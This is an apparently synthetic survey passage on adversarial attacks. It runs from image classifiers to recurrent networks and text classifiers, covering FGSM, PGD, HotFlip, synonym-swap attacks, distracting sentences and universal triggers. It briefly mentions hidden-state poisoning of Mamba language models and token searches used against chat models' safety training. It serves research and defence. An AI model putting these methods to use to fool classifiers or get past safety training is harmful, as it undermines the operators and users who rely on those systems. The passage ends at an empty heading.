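# Adversarial attacks beyond image classification: text and speech models, game-playing agents, segmentation and object detection

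## Adversarial examples in image classification and the step beyond it

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a trained model to make a mistake. Researchers first studied these examples in image classifiers, programs that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker takes a photograph that the classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then assigns a wrong label, often with high confidence. From 2016 onwards, researchers found the same weakness in models that read text, transcribe speech, play games and outline the objects in a street scene. Most of that later work uses methods and vocabulary from the research on images.

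Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to randomly chosen photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered picture in their printed sample "ostrich". In their tests on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but it was never right when they used designed changes about a sixteenth as strong.

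### The attack as an optimisation problem

A neural network computes its answer from the input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient guides each adjustment by showing how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can compute the same kind of gradient for the pixels and use it to change the image while keeping the weights fixed.

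Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Write x for the image, as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, f for the classifier, r for the change and t for the wrong label. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = t, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

Computing an exact solution is impractical for most deep networks, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label t. They searched for a weighting that gave the smallest change that still flipped the label.

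Later work more often gives the attacker a fixed perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), and looks for the most damaging change that the budget allows:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is the loss, y the correct label and δ the change. The smallest-change version measures how far each image lies from a mistake. The fixed-budget version yields one figure for a whole model, the share of images it still labels correctly at budget ε, which makes it handier for comparing defences.

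A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) observe in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that most papers choose whichever gives the stronger result. Researchers proposing an attack show that it can hit a target, which is harder. Those proposing a defence test it against untargeted attacks, because a model that resists these also resists targeted ones.

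Either version needs a way to measure the size of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the three measures that image researchers use most: l∞, l2 and l0. Researchers also use l1. The table gives all four measures for two changes, one spread thinly over 1,000 inputs and one concentrated on a single input.

| Measure | What it records | 0.01 on each of 1,000 inputs | 0.5 on one input |
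|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ | largest change to any input | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| l2 | ordinary straight-line distance | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| l1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 10 | 0.5 |
| l0 | number of inputs changed | 1,000 | 1 |

The thinly spread change is smaller under l∞ and l2, while the concentrated one is smaller under l1 and l0. A model that resists one kind of change can still fail on the other. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe an attack that altered a single pixel per image and still caused errors on 70.97% of the images tested. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these measures perfectly matches human judgement of similarity.

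### From a linear score to FGSM and PGD

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple addition over many inputs. Take the plainest possible model, a score that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

When an attacker adds a change η to the input x, the score becomes w·x + w·η. If no component of x may change by more than ε, the score rises most when every component moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = ε·sign(w). Each component then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score. If the n weights have average magnitude m, the score rises by ε·m·n.

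With 1,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.1 and a budget of 0.01 per input, each input shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, for a total of 1.0. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift the score by only about 0.03. An ordinary photograph has at least 100,000 inputs, enough for an attacker to shift the score by 100 with the same weights and budget per input.

A deep network is not linear, but over a short distance the gradient of its loss plays the part that the weights play above. Putting the gradient in their place gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

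x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack costs one gradient computation and one step. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a change through which people still read the digits without difficulty. A shallow classifier then erred on 99.9% of the images and a deeper network on 89.4%.

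Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude method as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and this explanation predicts that an image and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that a line drawn from an image in the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than a line drawn in a random direction. FGSM can still work because it only needs the signs of the gradient to stay roughly right over one step.

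Where the signs do change along the way, smaller steps with a fresh gradient each time do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is FGSM repeated in this manner:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) ).

Here α is the size of one step, and Π projects the result back into the budget. Under l∞, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

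Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each attack could change pixel values by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A network they had trained to resist attack kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and for each image the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured, without proof, that an attacker who relies on gradients will not do much better than PGD. They acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss may exist.

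### Access, transfer and universal perturbations

FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker has neither and can usually only submit inputs and see the outputs. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), such attackers either estimate the gradient from the model's outputs or build a substitute network and attack that instead.

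The substitute works because of transfer, which means that an adversarial example made for one model can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network raised the second network's error to only 5.9%. When the researchers scaled up the changes by about two thirds, that error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength.

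The attacker does not need a labelled dataset. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to generate inputs, have the target model label them, and train the substitute on those labels. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) used an improved version of this method against commercial classification services. With 800 queries to each service, they produced adversarial examples that Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the time and Google's 88.94%.

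Transfer is weaker when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites large-scale tests by Liu and colleagues, in which untargeted examples transferred easily but targeted ones rarely produced the target label on other models. Researchers still disagree about why examples transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so a perturbation in one direction can fool many of them. The 2020 survey leans towards a later proposal by Ilyas and colleagues, who argue that datasets contain patterns that help to predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse, and that networks of any design learn to use them.

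Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, searched for a single small change that alters the label of most images it is added to, which lets an attacker do all the computing beforehand. Their algorithm works through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that does, then shrinks the total back within a set limit. With an l∞ limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 test photographs, depending on which of six networks they attacked. A perturbation computed for one of these networks, VGG-19, also changed the labels of more than half of the photographs on each of the other five.

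### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

The most durable defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest over the weights θ:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In practice, each training step attacks the current batch of images and then adjusts the weights on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM and cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained on FGSM's one-step examples had no resistance to PGD. Networks trained on PGD examples reached 89.3% accuracy on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, though the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

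Many other defences looked better than this at first but later failed. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote new attacks that defeated it every time. They showed the need to test defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

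Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, then examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven of them only made the gradient useless to FGSM and PGD, and the adversarial examples still existed. Some of these defences first cleaned the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Because that step barely changes the image, an attacker can compute the gradient as if the step left the image unchanged. Using this and similar methods, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

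By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation by their own inventors. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen of these defences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what its inventors had claimed, generally with simpler attacks than the inventors had tried. Athalye and colleagues remark that a single working attack refutes a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. A reported robustness figure therefore reflects only the strongest attack tried so far.

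Progress since then has been slow. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten public CIFAR-10 models with accuracies of 43.21% to 70.69% under attacks with the same budget that Mądry and colleagues used. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies of 27% to 64% under attack and 82% to 94% on clean images for its own selection of models.

### From classifiers to sequences, agents and scenes

In 2013 and 2014, research on adversarial examples focused on image classifiers. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry a state from each step to the next. In 2017, Huang and colleagues attacked game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The same year, Xie and colleagues attacked semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image, and object detection,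 which draws a labelled box around each object.

Akhtar and Mian's survey groups these with attacks on autoencoders (networks that compress an image and rebuild it) and generative models (which produce new images) as attacks "beyond classification/recognition". In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) made autoencoders rebuild a different picture from the one they received, but this took much larger changes to the input than fooling a classifier does. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) reports successful attacks on two families of generative model and supports the view that the weakness is common to current network designs.

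The mathematics above applies only partly to these systems, because it relies on three features of image classification. First, pixel values are nearly continuous, so a step of 0.01 in any direction gives another valid image, whereas no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". Second, a classifier returns one label per input, which makes success easy to define. Speech recognisers and translators return whole sequences, and segmentation networks label every pixel, so the attacker has to decide how much of the output must be wrong and in what way. Third, a classifier's mistake on one image does not affect the next image. When an agent makes a wrong move, it changes what it will observe afterwards, and an opponent in the same environment can influence those observations just by moving.

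## Movie reviews and the first attack on a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time, such as one word of a movie review, and keeps a list of numbers, called its state, that sums up what it has read so far. This lets it handle inputs of any length. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) adapted gradient attacks from image research to these networks. By replacing about nine words in each review, they changed the answer of a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews positive or negative, on all 2,000 reviews they tried. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) credits them with the first adversarial examples for text.

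### Unfolding the loop

A gradient attack relies on the chain rule of calculus. It multiplies the derivatives of successive layers to find how the output depends on the input, and this requires a calculation that runs in one direction from input to output. A recurrent network has a loop instead, because its state feeds back into itself. In the simplest case, where the input, state and output at step t are single numbers xₜ, hₜ and yₜ,

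hₜ = tanh(w·hₜ₋₁ + u·xₜ + b) and yₜ = v·hₜ + c.

Here w, u and v are weights, b and c are constants, and tanh is a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Some of the same researchers had already built an attack on networks without loops, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It made a network classify handwritten digits as a chosen wrong digit in 97.10% of attempts, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average. The researchers left recurrent networks to future work because their derivative did not yet cover loops.

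The loop in a recurrent network can be removed once the length of the input is known. For a review of 71 words, the network updates its state 71 times, and each update uses only the state from the step before. Writing out each update as a separate layer, with the same weights in every layer, gives an ordinary network 71 layers deep. Papernot and colleagues took this technique, called unfolding, from papers of the late 1980s. They also point out that Goodfellow and colleagues had already used FGSM on a network with recurrent connections, although that network classified inputs of fixed size. The loop was therefore less of an obstacle than it seemed, and working with text turned out to be harder.

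With the network unfolded, an attacker can compute its Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how strongly each output responds to each input:

J[i, j] = ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ.

For the simple network above, the chain rule gives, whenever input step i comes no later than output step j,

∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = v · u · wʲ⁻ⁱ · (sᵢ · sᵢ₊₁ ⋯ sⱼ),

where sₜ = 1 − hₜ² is the slope of tanh at step t. When the states are close to zero, every slope is close to 1. Take a recurrent weight w of 0.5 and set u and v to 1. The Jacobian for three steps is then approximately:

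| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Raising the first input by 0.1 raises the third output by about 0.025, while the same change to the third input raises it by about 0.1. The zeros appear because no output depends on a later input. A change to the first input has the weakest effect on the third output but the largest total effect, since it moves all three outputs.

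In this example, the influence of an input halves with every step and falls below a billionth after thirty steps. Papernot and colleagues attacked a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network with a memory cell that can retain information over many steps.

### From a direction to a word

The classifier works on numbers, so it first looks up each word in a dictionary, which in this experiment held 10,000 frequent words and one shared entry for all the rest. Each entry had a list of 128 numbers, called a word embedding. The Jacobian gives the direction in which to move each of these numbers. An attacker could change the pixels of an image this way, but changing a word's embedding almost always produces a list of numbers that doesn't match any word.

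In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) trained text classifiers on slightly shifted word embeddings, which improved accuracy on ordinary reviews. They did not present the method as a defence, because a shifted embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot change the embeddings directly.

Papernot and colleagues instead looked for the dictionary word that lies most nearly in the desired direction. Their algorithm takes a classifier f, a review x and a dictionary D, and runs as follows:

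1. Record the class y that f assigns to x.
2. Make a copy of the review, x*.
3. Repeat lines 4 to 6 for as long as f assigns x* to class y.
4. Select a word in x*, at position i.
5. Find the word z in D for which the signs of x*[i] − z come closest to the signs of J(x)[i, y].
6. Put z in position i.
7. End the loop.
8. Return x*.

Line 5 compares embeddings one coordinate at a time. Where the Jacobian is positive, a larger coordinate raises the score of the current class, so the new word should have a smaller value there. The old value minus the new one is then also positive. Because there are only two classes, lowering the score of one favours the other.

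Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, the current word is at (0.2, −0.5, 0.1) and the Jacobian has the signs (+, −, +). Subtracting a candidate at (−0.3, 0.4, 0.6) from the current word gives (0.5, −0.9, −0.5), which matches two of the three signs. Subtracting a candidate at (0.1, −0.4, 0) gives (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which matches all three. The algorithm picks the second candidate, although it is much closer to the current word and may hardly change the score. The algorithm ignores how far the word moves along each coordinate and how much that coordinate affects the score.

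Line 4 gives no rule for choosing the position. As printed, line 5 uses the Jacobian of the original review throughout, whereas PGD computes a new gradient after every step. The algorithm has no perturbation budget, so it can keep replacing words until the class changes.

### Two thousand misclassified reviews

Papernot and colleagues trained their LSTM on a little over 2,000 reviews and tested it on 500 others. It classified every training review correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews. They then attacked 2,000 of the training reviews, which averaged 71.06 words. The LSTM misclassified all of them after an average of 9.18 word replacements, or about one in every eight words.

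In their printed example, replacing the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent" was enough to change the model's classification. A person would still read the result as an ungrammatical complaint. The algorithm had found a word whose strong positive associations outweighed the rest of the sentence.

Papernot and colleagues attacked a weak classifier. The gap between its 100% training accuracy and 78.21% test accuracy suggests that it had largely memorised its training reviews, and they report no attack on reviews it had not seen. Miyato and colleagues trained an LSTM on 25,000 reviews from the same collection, averaging 239 words each. Before they added their own method, it misclassified only 7.39% of test reviews, about a third of the attacked network's error rate.

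Later results make it unlikely that poor training explains the whole effect. In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) attacked an LSTM that classified 94.7% of Yelp reviews correctly. Random changes left its accuracy at 94.5%, but replacing about a tenth of the words with well-chosen synonyms cut it to 33.19%.

A more serious doubt is that the 2016 success rate of 100% counts every changed answer, and an unknown share of those answers may be correct for the altered reviews. If the algorithm replaces "terrible" with "excellent" in "a terrible film", the review becomes positive, so "positive" is the correct label. Nothing in the algorithm prevents this. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) lists no control on the size of the perturbation for this attack,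 and notes that deleting a single negation can change the sentiment of a sentence.

The movie-review experiment did not include human readers, who could have settled how large that share was. In their 2015 work on digits, the researchers had shown altered images to people online, who still named about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had changed fewer than 14.29% of the pixels.

Kuleshov and colleagues later compared the method with their own, which allows only replacement words that are close in meaning to the original and likely in context. Human judges found the examples made without these constraints to be poor. In one restaurant review, replacements such as "traditions" for "used" and "quibble" for "not" changed an LSTM's prediction from 100% negative to 97% positive. Papernot and colleagues had listed grammar and meaning as future work, and later text attacks focus on preserving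 both.

The attack is also white-box, since computing the Jacobian requires the network's weights. Three of the four researchers had already helped develop the substitute-network attack, which works without access to the weights, but they left adapting it to recurrent networks for future work.

They tested no defence. Kuleshov and colleagues later tried the training method of Miyato and colleagues on an LSTM that recognises genes in DNA, against an attack that swaps DNA letters without changing the resulting protein. Accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 33.9%, while accuracy on unaltered sequences stayed at about 95%. Training on shifted embeddings thus gives some protection even against attacks that can use only real symbols, but the network still misclassified about two-thirds of the attacked sequences.

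### Aiming at a whole output sequence

When a recurrent network returns a sequence instead of a label, an attacker who wants a particular sequence can rarely hope to match it exactly. Papernot and colleagues therefore generalised the attack problem. For a change z to the input and a desired output sequence y*, the attacker's task is to

minimise ‖z‖ subject to ‖f(x + z) − y*‖ < Δ,

where Δ is the largest error the attacker will accept. The size of z can be, for example, the number of steps changed.

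To change output step j, the attacker looks for input steps whose Jacobian entries are large in column j and small in the other columns. In the three-step example above, the third input is ideal for changing the third output because it affects nothing else. The first output is harder to change alone because the only input that affects it also changes the two later outputs. An attacker could cancel these side effects by moving the second input half as far in the opposite direction.

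Papernot and colleagues move each selected input in the direction sign(J[i, j]) · sign(y*ⱼ), which is sometimes the wrong direction. If the current output is 0.5 and the target is 0.2, the rule raises the output because the target is positive, but the output has to fall. The attacker should instead use the sign of the target minus the current output.

They tried the method on a small recurrent network trained on 100 artificial pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, with five numbers per input step and three per output step. The numbers were random, except that each output step depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. In the example they plot, the attack targeted one number in output step 5 and one in output step 8. It made large changes only to one number in input step 4 and one in input step 6. These gaps of one and two steps fit the delays built into the data.

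This shows that the Jacobian can locate the inputs that matter, at least in one case. Papernot and colleagues give no success rate or average size of change, and leave a quantitative evaluation to later work. The inputs were also continuous numbers, so the attack did not have to find real words. Speech recognisers and translators were later a much harder test of attacks on sequence outputs.

### Computing the perturbation while the input arrives

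Unfolding a recurrent network requires the whole input in advance, but an attacker disturbing a spoken command or sensor signal as it arrives does not yet have the later steps. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2019) treats this as a decision problem in which the attacker repeatedly observes the signal so far and chooses a perturbation for a coming moment, allowing for the time the computation takes.

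Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, recast the attack as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. The network's state is the system, and the perturbation is the control that steers it. They choose a function V(h) that is small when the state h lies in the region for the correct class and grows as the state moves away. Writing F for the rule that updates the state from the current input x, the perturbation at each step is

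d = α · sign( (∂F/∂x)ᵀ ∇V(h) ),

where α is the largest change allowed to any input value. This resembles FGSM applied to one step at a time, with distance from the correct region in place of the loss. It needs only the current input and the current state, so every step takes the same time to compute and the total cost grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The attacker still needs white-box access.

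The method is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best perturbation at each moment without planning ahead. Deka and colleagues compared it with a perturbation optimised over the whole sequence, using the simple task of classifying sine waves by their period. In the example they show, both methods made the network choose the wrong class with more than 94% confidence.

They also prove that a suitable perturbation always exists under a certain condition, roughly that the network's own updates drive nearby states apart. The perturbed state then moves steadily away from the original one. This does not guarantee misclassification, because a state can move a long way and still lie in the region for the correct class.

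In one experiment, Deka and colleagues fed MNIST digits to a recurrent network one row of pixels at a time. The network's accuracy fell from 96% to 61.34% when the attack could change each pixel by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to 29.76% at 0.1. In another experiment, the network classified a person's activity from motion sensors. The attack's success depended heavily on the target class. It turned "standing" into "sitting" every time but never into "lying down".

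For movie reviews, they faced the same shortage of valid embeddings as Papernot and colleagues, and they added constraints that the 2016 attack lacked. They used the language model GPT-2 to generate replacements that fitted the four preceding words, and a grammar tool to filter them by part of speech. From the best twenty, the attack chose the word closest to the original on the desired side of it. It went through each review only once, whereas the 2016 algorithm keeps replacing words until the label changes.

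The model rated one negative review 97.88% positive after changes that included replacing the first "bad" with "fantastic", although the altered text still contained complaints about a poor story and an even poorer script. Deka and colleagues acknowledge that some replacements still produce meaningless sentences. They print two altered reviews and give no success rate for the full collection, so they provide less evidence on text than on digits and sensors.

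*Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (2022) extends the real-time setting to goals that change during the attack. It treats a "clairvoyant" attacker, who can see all future inputs, as the ideal.

The carried state remains a weak point in newer designs. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests agents that use a recurrent model to predict their surroundings, and reports that attacks on the first half of an episode generally do more damage than attacks on the same number of frames in the second half. In the three-step table above, early changes likewise reach more of the later outputs. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) describes inserted text that overwrites the state of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the usual language model design, and badly impairs the model's recall of earlier material. The simpler version of this attack needs neither gradients nor access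 to the weights.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) shows that attackers can also raise the error of a forecasting model that carries a state, without knowing how the model works. It leaves to future work the goal of steering the output towards a chosen sequence, which Papernot and colleagues described in 2016.

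## Text classifiers attacked through characters, words and added phrases

The 2016 attack on movie reviews put in any word that changed the classifier's answer, regardless of the effect on meaning. Later researchers wanted to fool the classifier without changing the correct answer. Some attacks misspell words, some swap words for synonyms, and others add text to the unchanged original. Reported success rates depend more on how strictly researchers limit these changes than on how they search for them.

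### Estimating every character swap from one gradient

A classifier that reads text character by character can store each position as a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the character in that position is 1 and all the others are 0. Swapping character a for character b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The attack that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) present in *HotFlip* uses the gradient of the loss J for these entries to estimate what a swap would do:

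estimated rise in loss = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a).

If the gradient is 0.2 for the current character and 0.9 for the candidate, the estimated rise is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A 200-character text with a 70-symbol alphabet allows 200 × 69 = 13,800 single-character swaps. One gradient computation is enough to estimate the effect of every swap, whereas testing them all would take 13,800 runs of the classifier.

The estimate is rough because the gradient is exact only for tiny changes, and a swap is a full jump from 0 to 1. HotFlip therefore computes a new gradient after each swap. It also keeps the ten most promising altered texts at every stage, a method called beam search, since the best single swap may not be part of the best combination.

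Ebrahimi and colleagues used an attack called HotFlip on a network that sorts articles from AG's News, a standard news collection, into four topics. The network misclassified 8.27% of unaltered test articles. HotFlip could change up to 10% of an article's characters, and each altered word had to fall outside the vocabulary, which made an accidental change of meaning less likely. The attack fooled the network on more than 90% of articles even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When 50% confidence was enough, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%.

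Crowd workers were almost as accurate on attacked articles as on clean ones, with median accuracies of 85.71% and 87.49%. The network does worse than people because a single edit can move its internal representation of a word towards unrelated words. For example, the dictionary words closest to "loral", a misspelling of "local", included "moral" and "coral".

Ebrahimi and colleagues also used the method to attack a sentiment classifier by swapping whole words. They accepted a replacement only if it was close in meaning to the original and had the same part of speech, and they did not replace function words. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

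### Swapping words for synonyms

Other synonym attacks reached far higher success rates with looser limits. They are black-box attacks that rely on the classifier's labels and confidence scores. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate texts by selecting and combining the best ones. It works as follows:

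1. Make 60 altered copies of the text, each with one word replaced. To choose a replacement, take the eight nearest words in an embedding space built to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart. Keep the four that a language model rates most likely in the context, and use the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.
2. Stop if the best copy receives the wrong label.
3. Otherwise, pick pairs of copies, favouring those closest to success. Combine each pair by taking every word at random from one or the other, and replace one more word.
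4. Repeat from line 2, for up to 20 generations.

The first target was an LSTM that classified 90% of IMDB movie reviews correctly. The attack changed the classification of 97% of the reviews the model had got right, replacing 14.7% of the words on average. In one review, replacing "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", along with two milder changes, turned a negative prediction into a positive one. Repeating the replacement step on a single text, without a population, succeeded on only 52% of reviews. The second target was a model that classified sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The attack's success rate on this model was 70%, partly because the sentences it could change averaged only nine words.

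The genetic algorithm chooses words to replace at random, favoring those with many synonyms. Two later attacks save effort by ranking the words first. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) find the most damaging synonym for each word. They then score the word by combining two drops in the correct label's probability, one when that synonym replaces the word and one when the word becomes unknown to the classifier. An influential word with no damaging synonym therefore scores low. Their attack, PWWS, replaces words from the highest score down until the label changes.

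TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, ranks words by how much the correct label's probability falls when each is deleted. If a classifier gives a negative review a 95% probability of being negative, and 60% without "terrible", that word scores 0.35. Starting with the highest-scoring word, TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms with the same part of speech and discards any that make the sentence too different from the original, as measured by a separate network. If any remaining synonym changes the predicted label, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, it uses the synonym that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves on to the next word.

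The table gives results for both attacks. BERT, a large language model by 2018 standards, was trained on general text before being fine-tuned for each task.

| Attack | Victim | Data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | two-way LSTM | IMDB | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.38% |
| PWWS | LSTM | Yahoo! Answers, ten topics | 92.00% | 53.00% | 35.10% |
| TextFooler | LSTM | IMDB | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
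| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| TextFooler | BERT | AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| TextFooler | BERT | SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% |

The ranking accounts for much of TextFooler's success. When Jin and colleagues chose positions at random but replaced the same share of words, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on short movie reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. They also attacked fake-news detectors and found it easy to make a real article look fake, but much harder to make a fake article look real, which is what a publisher of fake news would want.

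The altered texts did not transfer well between models. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM. To get TextFooler's full effect, an attacker therefore has to query the target model directly, which for BERT took an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review.

### Distracting sentences and universal triggers

Attackers can add text instead of replacing words with synonyms. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph with a phrase from it. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

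Their main attack, AddSent, appends a sentence to the passage that resembles the question but does not answer it. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", the program first changes the question to ask about NBC and foreign distribution. It then picks a fake answer of the right type, here "Central Park", and combines the two into the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any sentence that conflicts with the true answer. The attack uses whichever of up to five approved versions produces the worst answer from the model.

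In Jia and Liang's tests, an added sentence lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. For the four models they examined closely, 96.6% of the new errors were phrases taken from the added sentence. A variant called AddAny searches for any ten words that lower a model's score, grammatical or not, and it cut the average F1 of those four models from 75.7% to 6.7%.

People scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs and 79.5% under AddSent. Much of that drop comes from taking the worst of several attempts, since people sometimes make mistakes on unaltered paragraphs too. When one added sentence was chosen at random, they scored 89.2%.

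Jia and Liang point out that image classifiers have the opposite weakness, since they respond too much to changes that do not matter. The reading models miss a change that does matter when they accept a sentence about NBC as the answer to a question about ABC.

AddSent writes a new sentence for each question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short phrase that works on almost any input, as universal perturbations do for images. For a wrong label ỹ, they search for the trigger t that will

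minimise the average over texts x of L(ỹ, f(t followed by x)).

The search for a trigger starts from a filler such as "the the the" and replaces its words using HotFlip's estimate, with the gradient averaged over a batch of texts. The attacker needs white-box access to the model to build the trigger but needs no access to use it.

Wallace and colleagues attacked an LSTM sentiment classifier with trigger phrases that excluded words expressing sentiment. Adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. For SNLI, they built triggers on two models and tested them on those two and a third. When the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, placing the word "nobody" before the second sentence reduced accuracy from about 90% to 0.5% or less on all three models.

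That result reveals a flaw in the data. "Nobody" has the strongest statistical association with contradiction of any word in SNLI's second sentences, and the models had learned this shortcut. Triggers for SQuAD exploited a different weakness. A model answered "new york" to 46.7% of "where" questions when one of these triggers preceded the paragraph. The rate rose to 100% when Wallace and colleagues shortened each question to the word "where", which suggests that the model was largely selecting a phrase of the right type.

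Researchers have since turned searches over tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read, against the safety training of chat models.

### What should replace "imperceptible"

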